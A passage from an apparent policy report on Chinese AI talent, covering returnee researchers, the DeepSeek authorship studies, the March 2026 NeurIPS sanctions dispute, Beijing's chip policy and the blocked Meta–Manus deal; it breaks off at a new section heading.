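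A different Yao Shunyu worked at Anthropic. He studied physics at Tsinghua and Stanford, joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left for Google DeepMind in September 2025, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026). In a blog post, *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), he wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was that he strongly disagreed with what he called Anthropic's anti-China statements, especially a recent announcement in which the company called China an "adversarial nation". He believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with it too. He said the remaining 60% was more complicated and mostly involved internal information he couldn't share.

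He went from one American lab to another, so the United States didn't lose him. His departure is evidence only that a company's public statements about China can help drive away a researcher who is willing to work in America. It is one case, and by his own account the statements were less than half of the reason.

### Why people go back

The number of returnees is still fairly small, according to The Business Times, though many hold important posts. Chinese universities and new research institutes have recruited at least several dozen AI academics with overseas backgrounds since 2020.

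Pay is one motive, though accounts of it conflict. Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing, recruits Chinese-born staff from companies such as Meta, Google and Anthropic. When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff, he quickly booked a trip to California. He told the Indian newspaper Mint that some clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries, though he has an interest in making the offers sound good. Pay in Silicon Valley is often two or three times as high as at China's big technology firms, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Both accounts can be true if Chinese companies pay exceptional salaries to a few people they badly want.

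A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore said large Chinese technology companies offer researchers below star level two to three million yuan a year, or very roughly $290,000 to $430,000, for technical management posts. Local governments add to this. Shenzhen advertises subsidies of more than $700,000 for qualified returnees, and one Shanghai district offers living allowances of up to nearly $300,000. China has also introduced a visa for scientists in the past two years, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

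Visas and career prospects come up together in interviews. Jeff Li, an engineer who left Microsoft for a Beijing company in 2021, told Mint that while on an H-1B work visa he had been nervous about leaving the United States in case he couldn't get back in. He had wanted to try product management, but felt that American companies tended to hire Chinese people for engineering jobs. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, also points to the "bamboo ceiling", the barriers that Asian staff face in American workplaces.

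Some researchers move to China because it offers them more resources. The AI scientist Zhu Song-Chun returned in 2020 after 28 years in America and founded a research institute in Beijing at the city government's invitation. According to The Business Times, he told a friend that he hadn't gone back to help China win and that China had given him resources he could never have had in the United States. He has also told Chinese state television that he could never have forgiven himself for refusing if his country needed him. His motives were evidently mixed, as are those of many others, who mention ageing parents, gun violence or discrimination.

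Returning also has drawbacks. People who have gone back complain of long hours and fierce competition, and Lee mentions political constraints on academia and the loss of foreign collaborators. Interviews like these can't show which motive matters most, and journalists tend to talk more to people who have moved than to people who considered moving but stayed.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Pan Zizheng chose DeepSeek over Nvidia in 2023, just after finishing a doctorate in computer science. After DeepSeek's success, Graham Allison of Harvard asked why Pan had chosen to use his talent in China. Most of DeepSeek's authors, though, seem to have spent their whole careers in China.

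The main evidence comes from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to look up all 223 researchers named as authors on DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex records the institutions researchers list on their publications, which gives a rough career history. Zegart and Johnston gave the name "Key Team" to 31 people who had worked on all five papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that covers two more papers, including the one on DeepSeek's V4 model.

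| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Of these, at least one US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Key Team members with only Chinese affiliations | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The 80 authors with American experience in the 2026 group stand out, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China. But in the first study, 31 of the 49 with American experience had an American affiliation for only one year, which could mean a visiting studentship. Only nine had one for five years or more, and three of those nine were still affiliated with American institutions. The later study found 13 who had stayed that long. Most of them had also gone back to China, and time spent in America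 didn't predict who returned.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers and then fails to keep them. Their data alone can't support that conclusion. They found that most DeepSeek authors with American experience are in China, but everyone in their data had worked on a paper for a Chinese company, so it would tend to leave out researchers who stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang, who started with people in the United States, found that 87 of 100 had stayed.

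Zegart and Johnston also describe the pattern of going abroad and returning as "strategic national investment". Elsewhere in the study, they acknowledge that affiliations don't show why anyone moved. For example, a student who goes home after a year at Carnegie Mellon may have left because the course ended.

The affiliations contain errors, probably quite a few. A catalogue like OpenAlex can combine the records of people who share a name, especially when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Some careers in the first study seem to combine different people's records in this way. Authors who had just worked on DeepSeek's models are listed with current posts at Boston Children's Hospital and a Florida healthcare company, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is listed as having moved back and forth between China and the United States several times.

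The update gives another reason to treat these counts with caution. Anyone who worked on all seven papers also worked on the first five, so the Key Team's 31 members should be the same people in both studies. Yet the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10. It is more likely that OpenAlex changed its records than that four members took posts abroad while still contributing to every DeepSeek paper.

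Mistakes of this kind credit researchers with other people's foreign posts, so they make the team look less home-grown than it is. Gaps in the data can have the opposite effect, since someone who took a master's degree in America without publishing there would appear to have stayed in China. Of the 356 authors, 85 have no known affiliation, so the home-grown share of the whole team could be anywhere from 41%, if all 85 had some foreign experience, to 65%, if none did.

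The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China, which also suggests a largely home-grown team. Zegart and Johnston list American affiliations for at least three of the same people, but both findings can be correct, since a research visit gives someone an affiliation without a degree. The central claim that a mostly Chinese-trained team built a model close to the frontier looks sound, even if the exact percentages are wrong.

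Zegart and Johnston's comparison with OpenAI is weaker. They argue that DeepSeek's central researchers were better published than the team behind OpenAI's o1 model. The Key Team had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for o1's authors. But this compares DeepSeek's 31 most consistent contributors with all 265 people on OpenAI's list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was only 249. Citations are also a poor guide to ability at a company that publishes little.

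### What a returnee brings

If DeepSeek could get so far with few people who had trained abroad, it isn't obvious how much a returnee adds. One possible answer draws on the physicist Yao, who compares AI research to the study of heat in the 17th century, when scientists had no correct theory but could still find useful laws through careful experiments. If he is right, much of a lab's knowledge consists of results from its own experiments, including failed ones, and outsiders can't work these out from first principles. He adds that core researchers no longer write papers. Hiring someone who has worked at the lab is then one of the few legal ways to get that knowledge.

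Lee says that researchers take tacit knowledge with them when they move, such as knowing which research questions are most useful. This kind of judgement probably stays valuable longer than a particular training technique, which a competitor may discover independently within months. It should be most valuable to companies short of computing power, as the Chinese ones are, because each failed experiment they avoid leaves more capacity for other experiments. This argument is plausible, but no study has measured the effect inside an AI company.

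A senior returnee can also direct other people's work. As head of research, Wu can change what a large company works on, which a junior engineer with the same knowledge couldn't. Tencent reports that activity on its Hunyuan models increased markedly after the former OpenAI researcher joined. But Tencent has an interest in presenting the appointment as a success, and a company that hires a well-known chief scientist is probably also spending more on AI.

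The actual measurements come from other sciences. *Brain Circulation and Knowledge Creation* (2026), a working paper by the economists Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, examines more than 600,000 papers published in highly selective journals between 2003 and 2022, mainly in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarizes it in *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. The economists inferred ethnicity from names and counted as a returnee any ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. This definition is rougher than the first-degree rule in the NeurIPS counts, because a chemist born in Chicago to Chinese parents would count as "returning" on first moving to an institution in Shanghai.

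The number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. To find out what they contributed, Ru and colleagues studied scientists in China before and after their first joint paper with one. They included only scientists who already had co-authors outside China, to separate the effect of the returnee from that of having any international collaborator. The scientists' quality scores, which were based on citations, rose by about 8% in the year of the first joint paper and were about 15% higher three years later.

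They also looked at local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a 17% higher quality score for these scientists. The returnee probably didn't cause all of this increase. The calculation adjusts for the institution's existing strength, but a university that starts hiring from abroad may also be buying equipment and recruiting better students. The result for direct collaborators is more convincing, though returnees may still choose to work with people whose careers were about to advance anyway.

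These estimates don't transfer easily to AI companies. Some of the gain may come from knowing how elite journals work, which doesn't help a company train a model. The gains were also clear in chemistry and physics but weak or absent in the life sciences, and AI could resemble either. Still, the study makes it more plausible that a returnee can influence colleagues' work for years.

Moonshot and DeepSeek offer a crude comparison. Yang founded Moonshot after returning from America, while DeepSeek relied mostly on people who had never left China, and each has at some point had the most capable Chinese model. What Yang learned in America may have helped Moonshot progress faster, but DeepSeek's record shows that a Chinese company can come within months of the frontier without a returnee founder. That doesn't make DeepSeek independent of American research, since its staff could read American papers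 and use American open models from Hangzhou.

### Who gains more

People who study this movement of researchers draw different conclusions from it. Zegart and Johnston stress that America is educating people who go on to strengthen its main rival. Sheehan told Metz and Tan that the American AI industry is "the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent", and he argues that the benefits far outweigh the risk of espionage. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in the same article that losing these researchers would threaten American companies' lead.

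More than 90% of Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates, the rate had fallen to about 83% as of 2023, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

Surveys conflict on whether Chinese doctoral students plan to stay abroad. In an American government census of new doctorate holders, four out of five of the roughly 6,700 Chinese nationals who graduated between July 2023 and June 2024 intended to stay in the United States. In a LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 overseas Chinese doctoral students in 2025, 59% planned to return to China, up from 38% a year earlier. The LinkedIn survey covers students abroad in general, not just those in the United States, and people who answer a survey on a job-hunting site may be unusually interested in moving.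 The census is the better guide to the United States, but it is older, and opinion may have changed since.

The stay rates make it possible to say how valuable a returnee would have to be for the United States to lose from the exchange. Suppose a share s of Chinese graduates stays and the rest go to China, and count a gain for Chinese AI as an equal loss for America. The losses exceed the gains only if the average returnee adds more than

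s / (1 − s)

times as much to Chinese AI as the average person who stays adds to American AI. At a stay rate of 90% the threshold is 9. At 83% it is about 4.9. For Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of AI researchers, where 87 stayed and 10 went to China, it is 8.7.

A returnee's work counts only to the extent that time in America made it possible. Someone as able as Yang might have started a good AI company without going to Carnegie Mellon, though probably a different one. This makes the threshold harder to reach. But people who return may be better than average, as the careers of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees suggest. Ru and colleagues also found that, among Chinese scientists in America, the gap in likelihood of returning between top and weaker performers grew by about 3 percentage points from 2003 to 2022. Nearly all of that change came from chemistry.

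A few people like Wu or Yang could conceivably be worth nine ordinary researchers to a company. But exceptional researchers also stay, including some who worked on GPT-4 or whom Meta recruited for its superintelligence lab. The differences in this evidence are much too small to make the average returnee nearly nine times as valuable as the average person who stays. So the United States has very probably gained more than it has lost from training Chinese AI researchers, at least so far.

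The trend is less favourable. If stay rates fell to 70%, the threshold would be only 2.3, and a few outstanding returnees could significantly affect the balance. Lee thinks a shrinking number of new students may be a bigger problem than the departures, because today's doctoral students are the people American labs would otherwise hire in five years. Refusing to train Chinese students would prevent some returns, but at current rates the United States would lose several people who would have stayed for each one who would have left. Such a policy would also do nothing about the 145 DeepSeek authors who, as far as the records show, have never worked or studied outside China.

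## Mandarin at the conference, and the 2026 dispute over sanctioned institutions

Attendees of machine-learning conferences often remark on how much Mandarin they hear. In ChinaTalk's *Reflections from NeurIPS*, about the December 2023 conference in New Orleans, the author guessed that at least 30% of attendees spoke fluent Chinese, half of them with Chinese affiliations and half with American ones, and that less than a quarter were native English speakers.

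Lei Mao's *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* gives higher figures. Mao was an area chair, overseeing the review of a batch of submissions. More than half of the authors and 95% of the reviewers in that batch were Chinese, though Mao didn't check how many of them were outside China.

ChinaTalk's author concluded that immigrants and researchers outside the United States drive the field, and that everyone would lose if politics split the American and Chinese research communities. Mao concluded that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, hadn't exaggerated in saying that half of AI researchers are Chinese. Neither drew a conclusion about security. One batch of papers is weak evidence for Huang's claim, since conferences match papers to reviewers by subject. Mao also presumably went by names, which don't show whether someone was born in Chengdu or Vancouver. The Carnegie count, in which 57% of the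 2025 authors had first degrees from China, is better evidence, at least for people who publish at NeurIPS.

### What a listener can infer

The same author data show that a listener can infer little about a stranger from hearing them speak Mandarin. Of the 5,903 authors with a Chinese first degree, 69% work in China and about 1,254 (21%) work in the United States, but they make up 36% of the 3,514 authors working there.

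The odds that a Mandarin speaker at a conference works in China also depend on where the conference is. In the 2022 data, 57% of Chinese-origin authors worked in China and 32% in the United States, while ChinaTalk guessed an even split. The two groups would have been equal in number at the New Orleans conference if those working in the United States were 1.8 times as likely to attend, which is easy to believe given the cost of flights from China and the difficulty of getting an American visa.

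A listener can guess a Mandarin speaker's employer more easily than their citizenship, but will often get even the employer wrong. Some Mandarin speakers are naturalised Americans, and others come from Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. None of the data measure loyalty. Two colleagues from Google may speak Mandarin to each other simply because it is easier for them than English.

### What people go there for

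NeurIPS papers are free online, so people who travel overseas to attend usually want more than the papers. The blogger akkikiki used X to find people who had invited others to get in touch, arranged one-to-one chats in the hallways of the 2025 conference, and called the result a huge success.

Companies go to NeurIPS to recruit. ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor in 2025, and the recruiters at its booth spoke English and Chinese, according to the Nikkei Asia report that KrASIA republished. Ant Group, Taobao and the short-video company Kuaishou also had booths and hoped to attract returnees. ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle as well as Beijing, so a Chinese student it hires at NeurIPS might stay in the United States.

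This was already happening before 2025. Semafor's *NeurIPS the hottest event for recruiting AI talent* describes how a Tencent recruiter at the 2023 conference hung flyers in English and Mandarin asking applicants to make contact on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Zhipu, Amazon and the trading firm Citadel were also there.

WeChat groups let people who aren't at the conference follow some of the conversation. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, which produced *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, ran one for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Bremen in August 2026. It promised members news of deadlines, discussion of the talks, a collection of the conference posters and company for dinner. A student in Wuhan without a German visa could presumably have followed much of the conference through the group. Networks of former classmates probably serve a similar purpose, but they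 leave little public record.

Nearly all of this is open science or ordinary hiring. Boris the Brave (2025), in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, observes that most of the research on show is half a year out of date because publishing is slow, and that visitors don't see the commercial side of AI. It would be a leak, however, if an employee of a closed lab told a friend over dinner which training methods had failed. That would break the employee's duty of confidence in any language, and it would help a rival in San Francisco as much as one in Hangzhou. Such conversations may well happen at conferences, but no one could count them because they would leave no trace.

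Peer review is a more awkward case, because reviewers read work months before it becomes public. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions or to use their ideas, code or results before publication, but a reviewer in any country could break that rule.

### The dispute of March 2026

On March 23, 2026, NeurIPS released its handbook for the year's conference, with a clause barring submissions from sanctioned institutions. The foundation that runs NeurIPS is in California and has to obey American sanctions law. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the clause as covering anyone on the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDNs), or affiliated with someone on it. Americans may do almost no business with the people and organisations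 on this list.

The trouble came from a link to a search tool from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. Authors who used it would have concluded that NeurIPS had banned Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, the two companies named in The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The database also included the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

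The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, responded on March 25 by calling on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to drop the conference from its recommended list. The threat had some force because Chinese universities use the CCF's ratings in promotion decisions. The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott the next day.

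Individuals withdrew too. Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng of Tencent turned down senior roles at the conference, as Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported. Some people with no stake in the list also withdrew, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who refused to review any papers that year.

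The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main umbrella body for scientific societies, had more money to withhold. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that CAST accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". In its *Statement* (2026) of March 27, CAST stopped taking applications for funds to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to conferences in China and to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for CAST-funded projects.

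CAST's measures were milder than many headlines suggested. It didn't forbid anyone to submit or attend, and said it would still recognise the academic influence of such papers if Chinese societies evaluated them fairly.

NeurIPS backed down the same day, soon after CAST's announcement, Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said there was "never an intention to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations". It replaced the link and clarified that the restriction applied only to SDNs.

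The explanation is believable. If Global Times quotes the original clause correctly, the text already named the narrower list and only the link led to a broader one. The protests still probably explain why NeurIPS corrected the error within four days. About 41% of its authors work in China, and it depends on volunteers to review papers. For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS invited 1,021 reviewers and recruited only 353. But Chinese pressure worked because the law had never required the wider ban, and the ban on SDNs remains.

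### Submissions and attendance afterwards

Despite the apology, CAST hadn't changed its position by mid-April, and one researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was still unsure whether to submit. Another scientist, a former area chair, said many of his peers had decided not to because they feared that others in China would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that it would hurt their careers.

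It isn't clear how many carried this out. NeurIPS's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops* (2026) reports 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, but doesn't break them down by country. A total for the main conference wouldn't show how many Chinese authors stayed away either. Submissions grew by 38% in 2025, to the 21,575 counted in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and with growth like that, many Chinese authors could stay away without the total falling.

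IJCAI is a rough comparison. Chinese authors submitted more than 4,000 papers to it in 2026, over 60% of the total, even though the CCF had downgraded it from category A to B. 雷峰网 concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of CCF ratings. That may be right, but the argument over the downgrade had run for only a little over half a year by late August, so many of the authors had probably started their papers before it began. A lower rating also deters authors less than a call for a boycott does.

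Getting to conferences is a separate problem for Chinese researchers. IJCAI in Bremen had 669 registrations from China, the most of any country, but the reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants there. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, blamed visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had rejected many applicants. Jiang reported in *NeurIPS, the ‘AI Olympics’, gets new hurdles in Canada* that Chinese researchers also had trouble getting visas for NeurIPS 2024. Beijing has advised some AI researchers against travelling to the United States. If few people from China attend NeurIPS 2026, the boycott will be only one of several possible reasons.

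The two sides kept working together at the conference's senior levels. The 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was due to give the first invited talk in Sydney on December 8. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), no serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or research institute had given an invited talk at the main conference before. The dispute looks more like a partial boycott than a break, though only a count of the 2026 authors by country could confirm that.

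### Should conferences limit contact?

The best argument for limits is that an American foundation has to obey American law, but how much the law requires is less obvious. According to The Transmitter, OFAC in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, which let the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers go on reviewing work from Iran and Cuba. That decision concerned countries, so it doesn't settle what a conference may do for a listed institution. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, suggests that NeurIPS should at least tell people whether it has asked for an exemption. A later version of the handbook instead cut the passage on eligibility to one line that refers authors to "the U.S. State Department Guidelines", although OFAC is part of the Treasury.

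Roudi and others would also be happy to see conferences leave the United States. Moving would help people who can't get American visas, but it wouldn't remove the sanctions rule. NeurIPS had already chosen Sydney as its main site for 2026, and the rule applied anyway because the foundation is American.

Preventing leaks is a much weaker reason for a rule like the March 23 one. A ban on submissions from Huawei keeps its research out of the conference, but its engineers can still download everyone else's. To protect its secrets, a lab has to control what its own staff disclose, which it can do without knowing who is in the audience.

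American researchers would lose a good deal by cutting themselves off from Chinese work. Dmytro Lopushanskyy examined the 5,356 papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, and attributed 43.7% to mainland China and 31.9% to the United States, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent together produced 447, or about 8%. American institutions still led among the papers chosen for oral presentation, with about 40% against China's 30%, so the best work was less concentrated in China than accepted papers overall. But some of what Chinese researchers present is hard to learn about anywhere else. Liu planned to discuss a project in which 300 AI agents worked together for two months on the later stages of training a model with about 400 billion parameters. That talk could help outsiders judge how far Chinese labs have automated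 their own research.

Recruitment benefits both countries, and the booths at NeurIPS draw some people back to China. The United States has more to lose if the contact ends, because most Chinese-origin researchers who settled there have stayed. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it is already very hard to get any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

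The safety argument is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Boris the Brave went to NeurIPS largely to meet other safety researchers, and the Sydney programme includes an invited talk on making AI agents follow human values. If Chinese and American researchers find similar dangers in their models, both sides gain from hearing about them early. It is hard to say how much of this exchange takes place. Ren Mengye of New York University, the conference's communications chair in 2025, sees "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and describes colleagues who worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

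Joint Chinese and American work in AI peaked in 2019, well before the dispute, according to Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications. The events of March gave Chinese scientific bodies another reason to build up their own conferences, and within weeks they were asking organisers in China how to make them more competitive. If much of the best Chinese work moves to those conferences, American researchers will probably have more trouble following it than Chinese researchers have following NeurIPS, because far more Chinese scientists read English than American scientists read Chinese.

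## Beijing's response to DeepSeek and Manus

DeepSeek got the attention of China's leaders almost at once. On January 20, 2025, the day the company released R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang heard comments on the government's plans for the year. Four weeks later Xi Jinping met a group of private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Liang and the founders of Huawei and Alibaba. Until then High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded, had funded DeepSeek, so state attention doesn't explain R1, though it may explain some of what has happened to Chinese AI since.

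This attention can help or hinder a country that is behind. Money and computing power help it catch up. But a government that cares about AI also tends to tell companies which chips to buy and whom they may sell themselves to, and to tell researchers where they may travel, which can slow the country's progress. Beijing has provided some support and imposed some controls of this kind.

### Money and the AI Plus plan

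The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the main plan, AI Plus, in August 2025. Its headline targets are adoption rates for AI devices, agents and similar applications of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the plan aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). A factory that installs an inspection system built on Alibaba's Qwen brings the company some income and experience, but this helps China's frontier models only indirectly, if at all.

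Much of the public money has a similar purpose. China has a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, and Chan names "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) as one of its key targets. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data.

These sums are smaller than what American companies spend. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. When Chan testified, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. The entire Chinese fund, if spent on AI data centres in a single year, would equal about a fifth of that.

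American rules stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips at any price, so money isn't their only constraint. The state's help with electricity may matter more than its funding. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, while American AI companies increasingly warn that they can't get enough power. Plentiful electricity makes it more practical to run large numbers of weaker chips, as Chinese companies often have to.

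The Chinese government also gives AI companies political duties. Since August 2023, its rules have required public chatbots and similar services to uphold "core socialist values", and many providers must pass a security assessment before launch. This takes staff time that an American competitor can spend on other work. The burden is probably small compared with that of a chip shortage, but it falls on the same few companies.

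### Pressure to use Chinese chips

Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese chips made up 41% of it, and about half of those came from Huawei, according to industry figures Chan cites. He attributes the change largely to US policy. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Chinese leaders responded by making self-sufficiency a priority, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve it.

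Switching chips in the middle of training a model takes a lot of engineering work. Engineers have usually written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to adapt it. They also have to work out whether faults come from the new hardware or their own code. A training run can use thousands of chips together for weeks, so a fault that would be minor on a single machine may stop the whole run.

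DeepSeek is the clearest reported case of state attention slowing down a leading Chinese lab. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of R1, and that it ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train the successor, R2, on them. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, the less demanding job of running a finished model. R2 missed its planned May release. The report, which relied on unnamed sources, also attributed the delay to slow labelling of training data, so the chips may not account for all of it.

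A second piece of evidence is Donald Trump's remark, reported in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". Trump isn't a neutral witness to Chinese policy, but if he is right, Beijing turned down computing power that Chinese companies could have used immediately, to keep customers for Huawei.

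The case for doing so depends on long-term benefits. Huawei and its rivals need large orders to pay for better chips, and they need demanding users to find the faults. Chan expects Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000. Manufacturing is the bottleneck because Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. They instead print each fine layer in several passes on older machines, and every extra pass adds cost and another chance to spoil the chip. They still hope to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

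Chan thinks American export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry later. Beijing's pressure on its own companies probably works the same way, hurting labs like DeepSeek now but possibly helping them in some years. The size of that benefit depends partly on Washington, because a lab that has learned to train on Ascend chips would suffer less if American controls became tighter.

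A shortage of computing power has also pushed Chinese labs towards methods that need less computation. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. DeepSeek devised a more efficient version of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, and Z.ai adopted it. Chan calls these real innovations, though they are a response to the shortage rather than to orders from Beijing.

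### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for users. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus in March 2025. Three months later it moved its headquarters to Singapore, laid off much of its Chinese staff and stopped serving users in China, according to the state broadcaster CGTN in AFPBB News' *中国がManus買収を禁止*.

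On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was "joining Meta" in a deal worth about $2 billion. Neither side was Chinese on paper. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* notes that Meta is a Delaware company and that a Singapore company operated Manus. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says the deal closed in December 2025 and that Meta had already integrated the business when Beijing stepped in, although some reports describe the purchase as planned or proposed.

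Chinese officials spent the following months investigating whether Manus had transferred technology abroad illegally. In March 2026 they barred its chief executive from leaving China, according to press reports cited by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls. The Financial Times reported that the ban applied to two co-founders. On April 2 the commerce ministry's spokesman said the government supported companies operating across borders if they obeyed Chinese law and completed the legal procedures, according to the Japanese edition of People's Daily.

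On April 27, an office under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it, according to *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project* (Cheng, 2026) in the state-run China Daily. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) notes that the NDRC's one-line statement cited "laws and regulations" and gave no further reasons. A day later, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the order and about the two executives who reportedly couldn't leave the country. The spokesman referred specific questions to "the competent Chinese authorities", according to *China conducts reviews of foreign investment in accordance with laws and regulations* (Global Times, 2026). The order is therefore on the public record, while the evidence for the exit bans comes from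 press reports.

An unnamed lawyer cited by CGTN gives the fullest public defence of China's jurisdiction. The lawyer argues that Chinese engineers did most of the early research in China, and that the company then moved its entire core business abroad and sold it to a foreign buyer. On this view, the sale counted as a foreign investment in a Chinese business under security review rules that took effect in 2021, wherever the company was incorporated. According to Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), the prohibition was probably the first time China had publicly used those rules to prohibit a foreign acquisition in AI. Singapore didn't contest China's claim. Its minister for national development said that the case broke no local law and that Singapore doesn't decide whether a technology company may leave its home country, according to Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026).

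Meta complied. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, and that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data created since the day of the sale. By September the founders were running Manus as an independent company again. It was still unclear who would own it, but *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) mentioned talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

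Beijing prevented Meta from keeping Manus, but China has gained little so far. The company is still in Singapore, and it had dismissed much of its Chinese staff before the sale. China would gain more if Tencent took a large stake. The order also had little direct effect on frontier AI, since Manus builds agents and doesn't compete to train the most capable models. Its main effect is probably on other founders, who now know that moving to Singapore won't stop Beijing from intervening in a sale.

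Chinese officials and state media say founders shouldn't read too much into the Manus case. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, argues that AI companies remain free to go abroad. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* quotes an NDRC spokesman as saying, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment". Bloomberg had reported that government agencies were requiring some well-known AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. Both can be true, because requiring approval is not the same as requiring companies to refuse the investment. But start-ups that depend on foreign investors would find it harder to raise money, and Chinese labs already have much less capital than American ones.

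### MiroMind's firewalls

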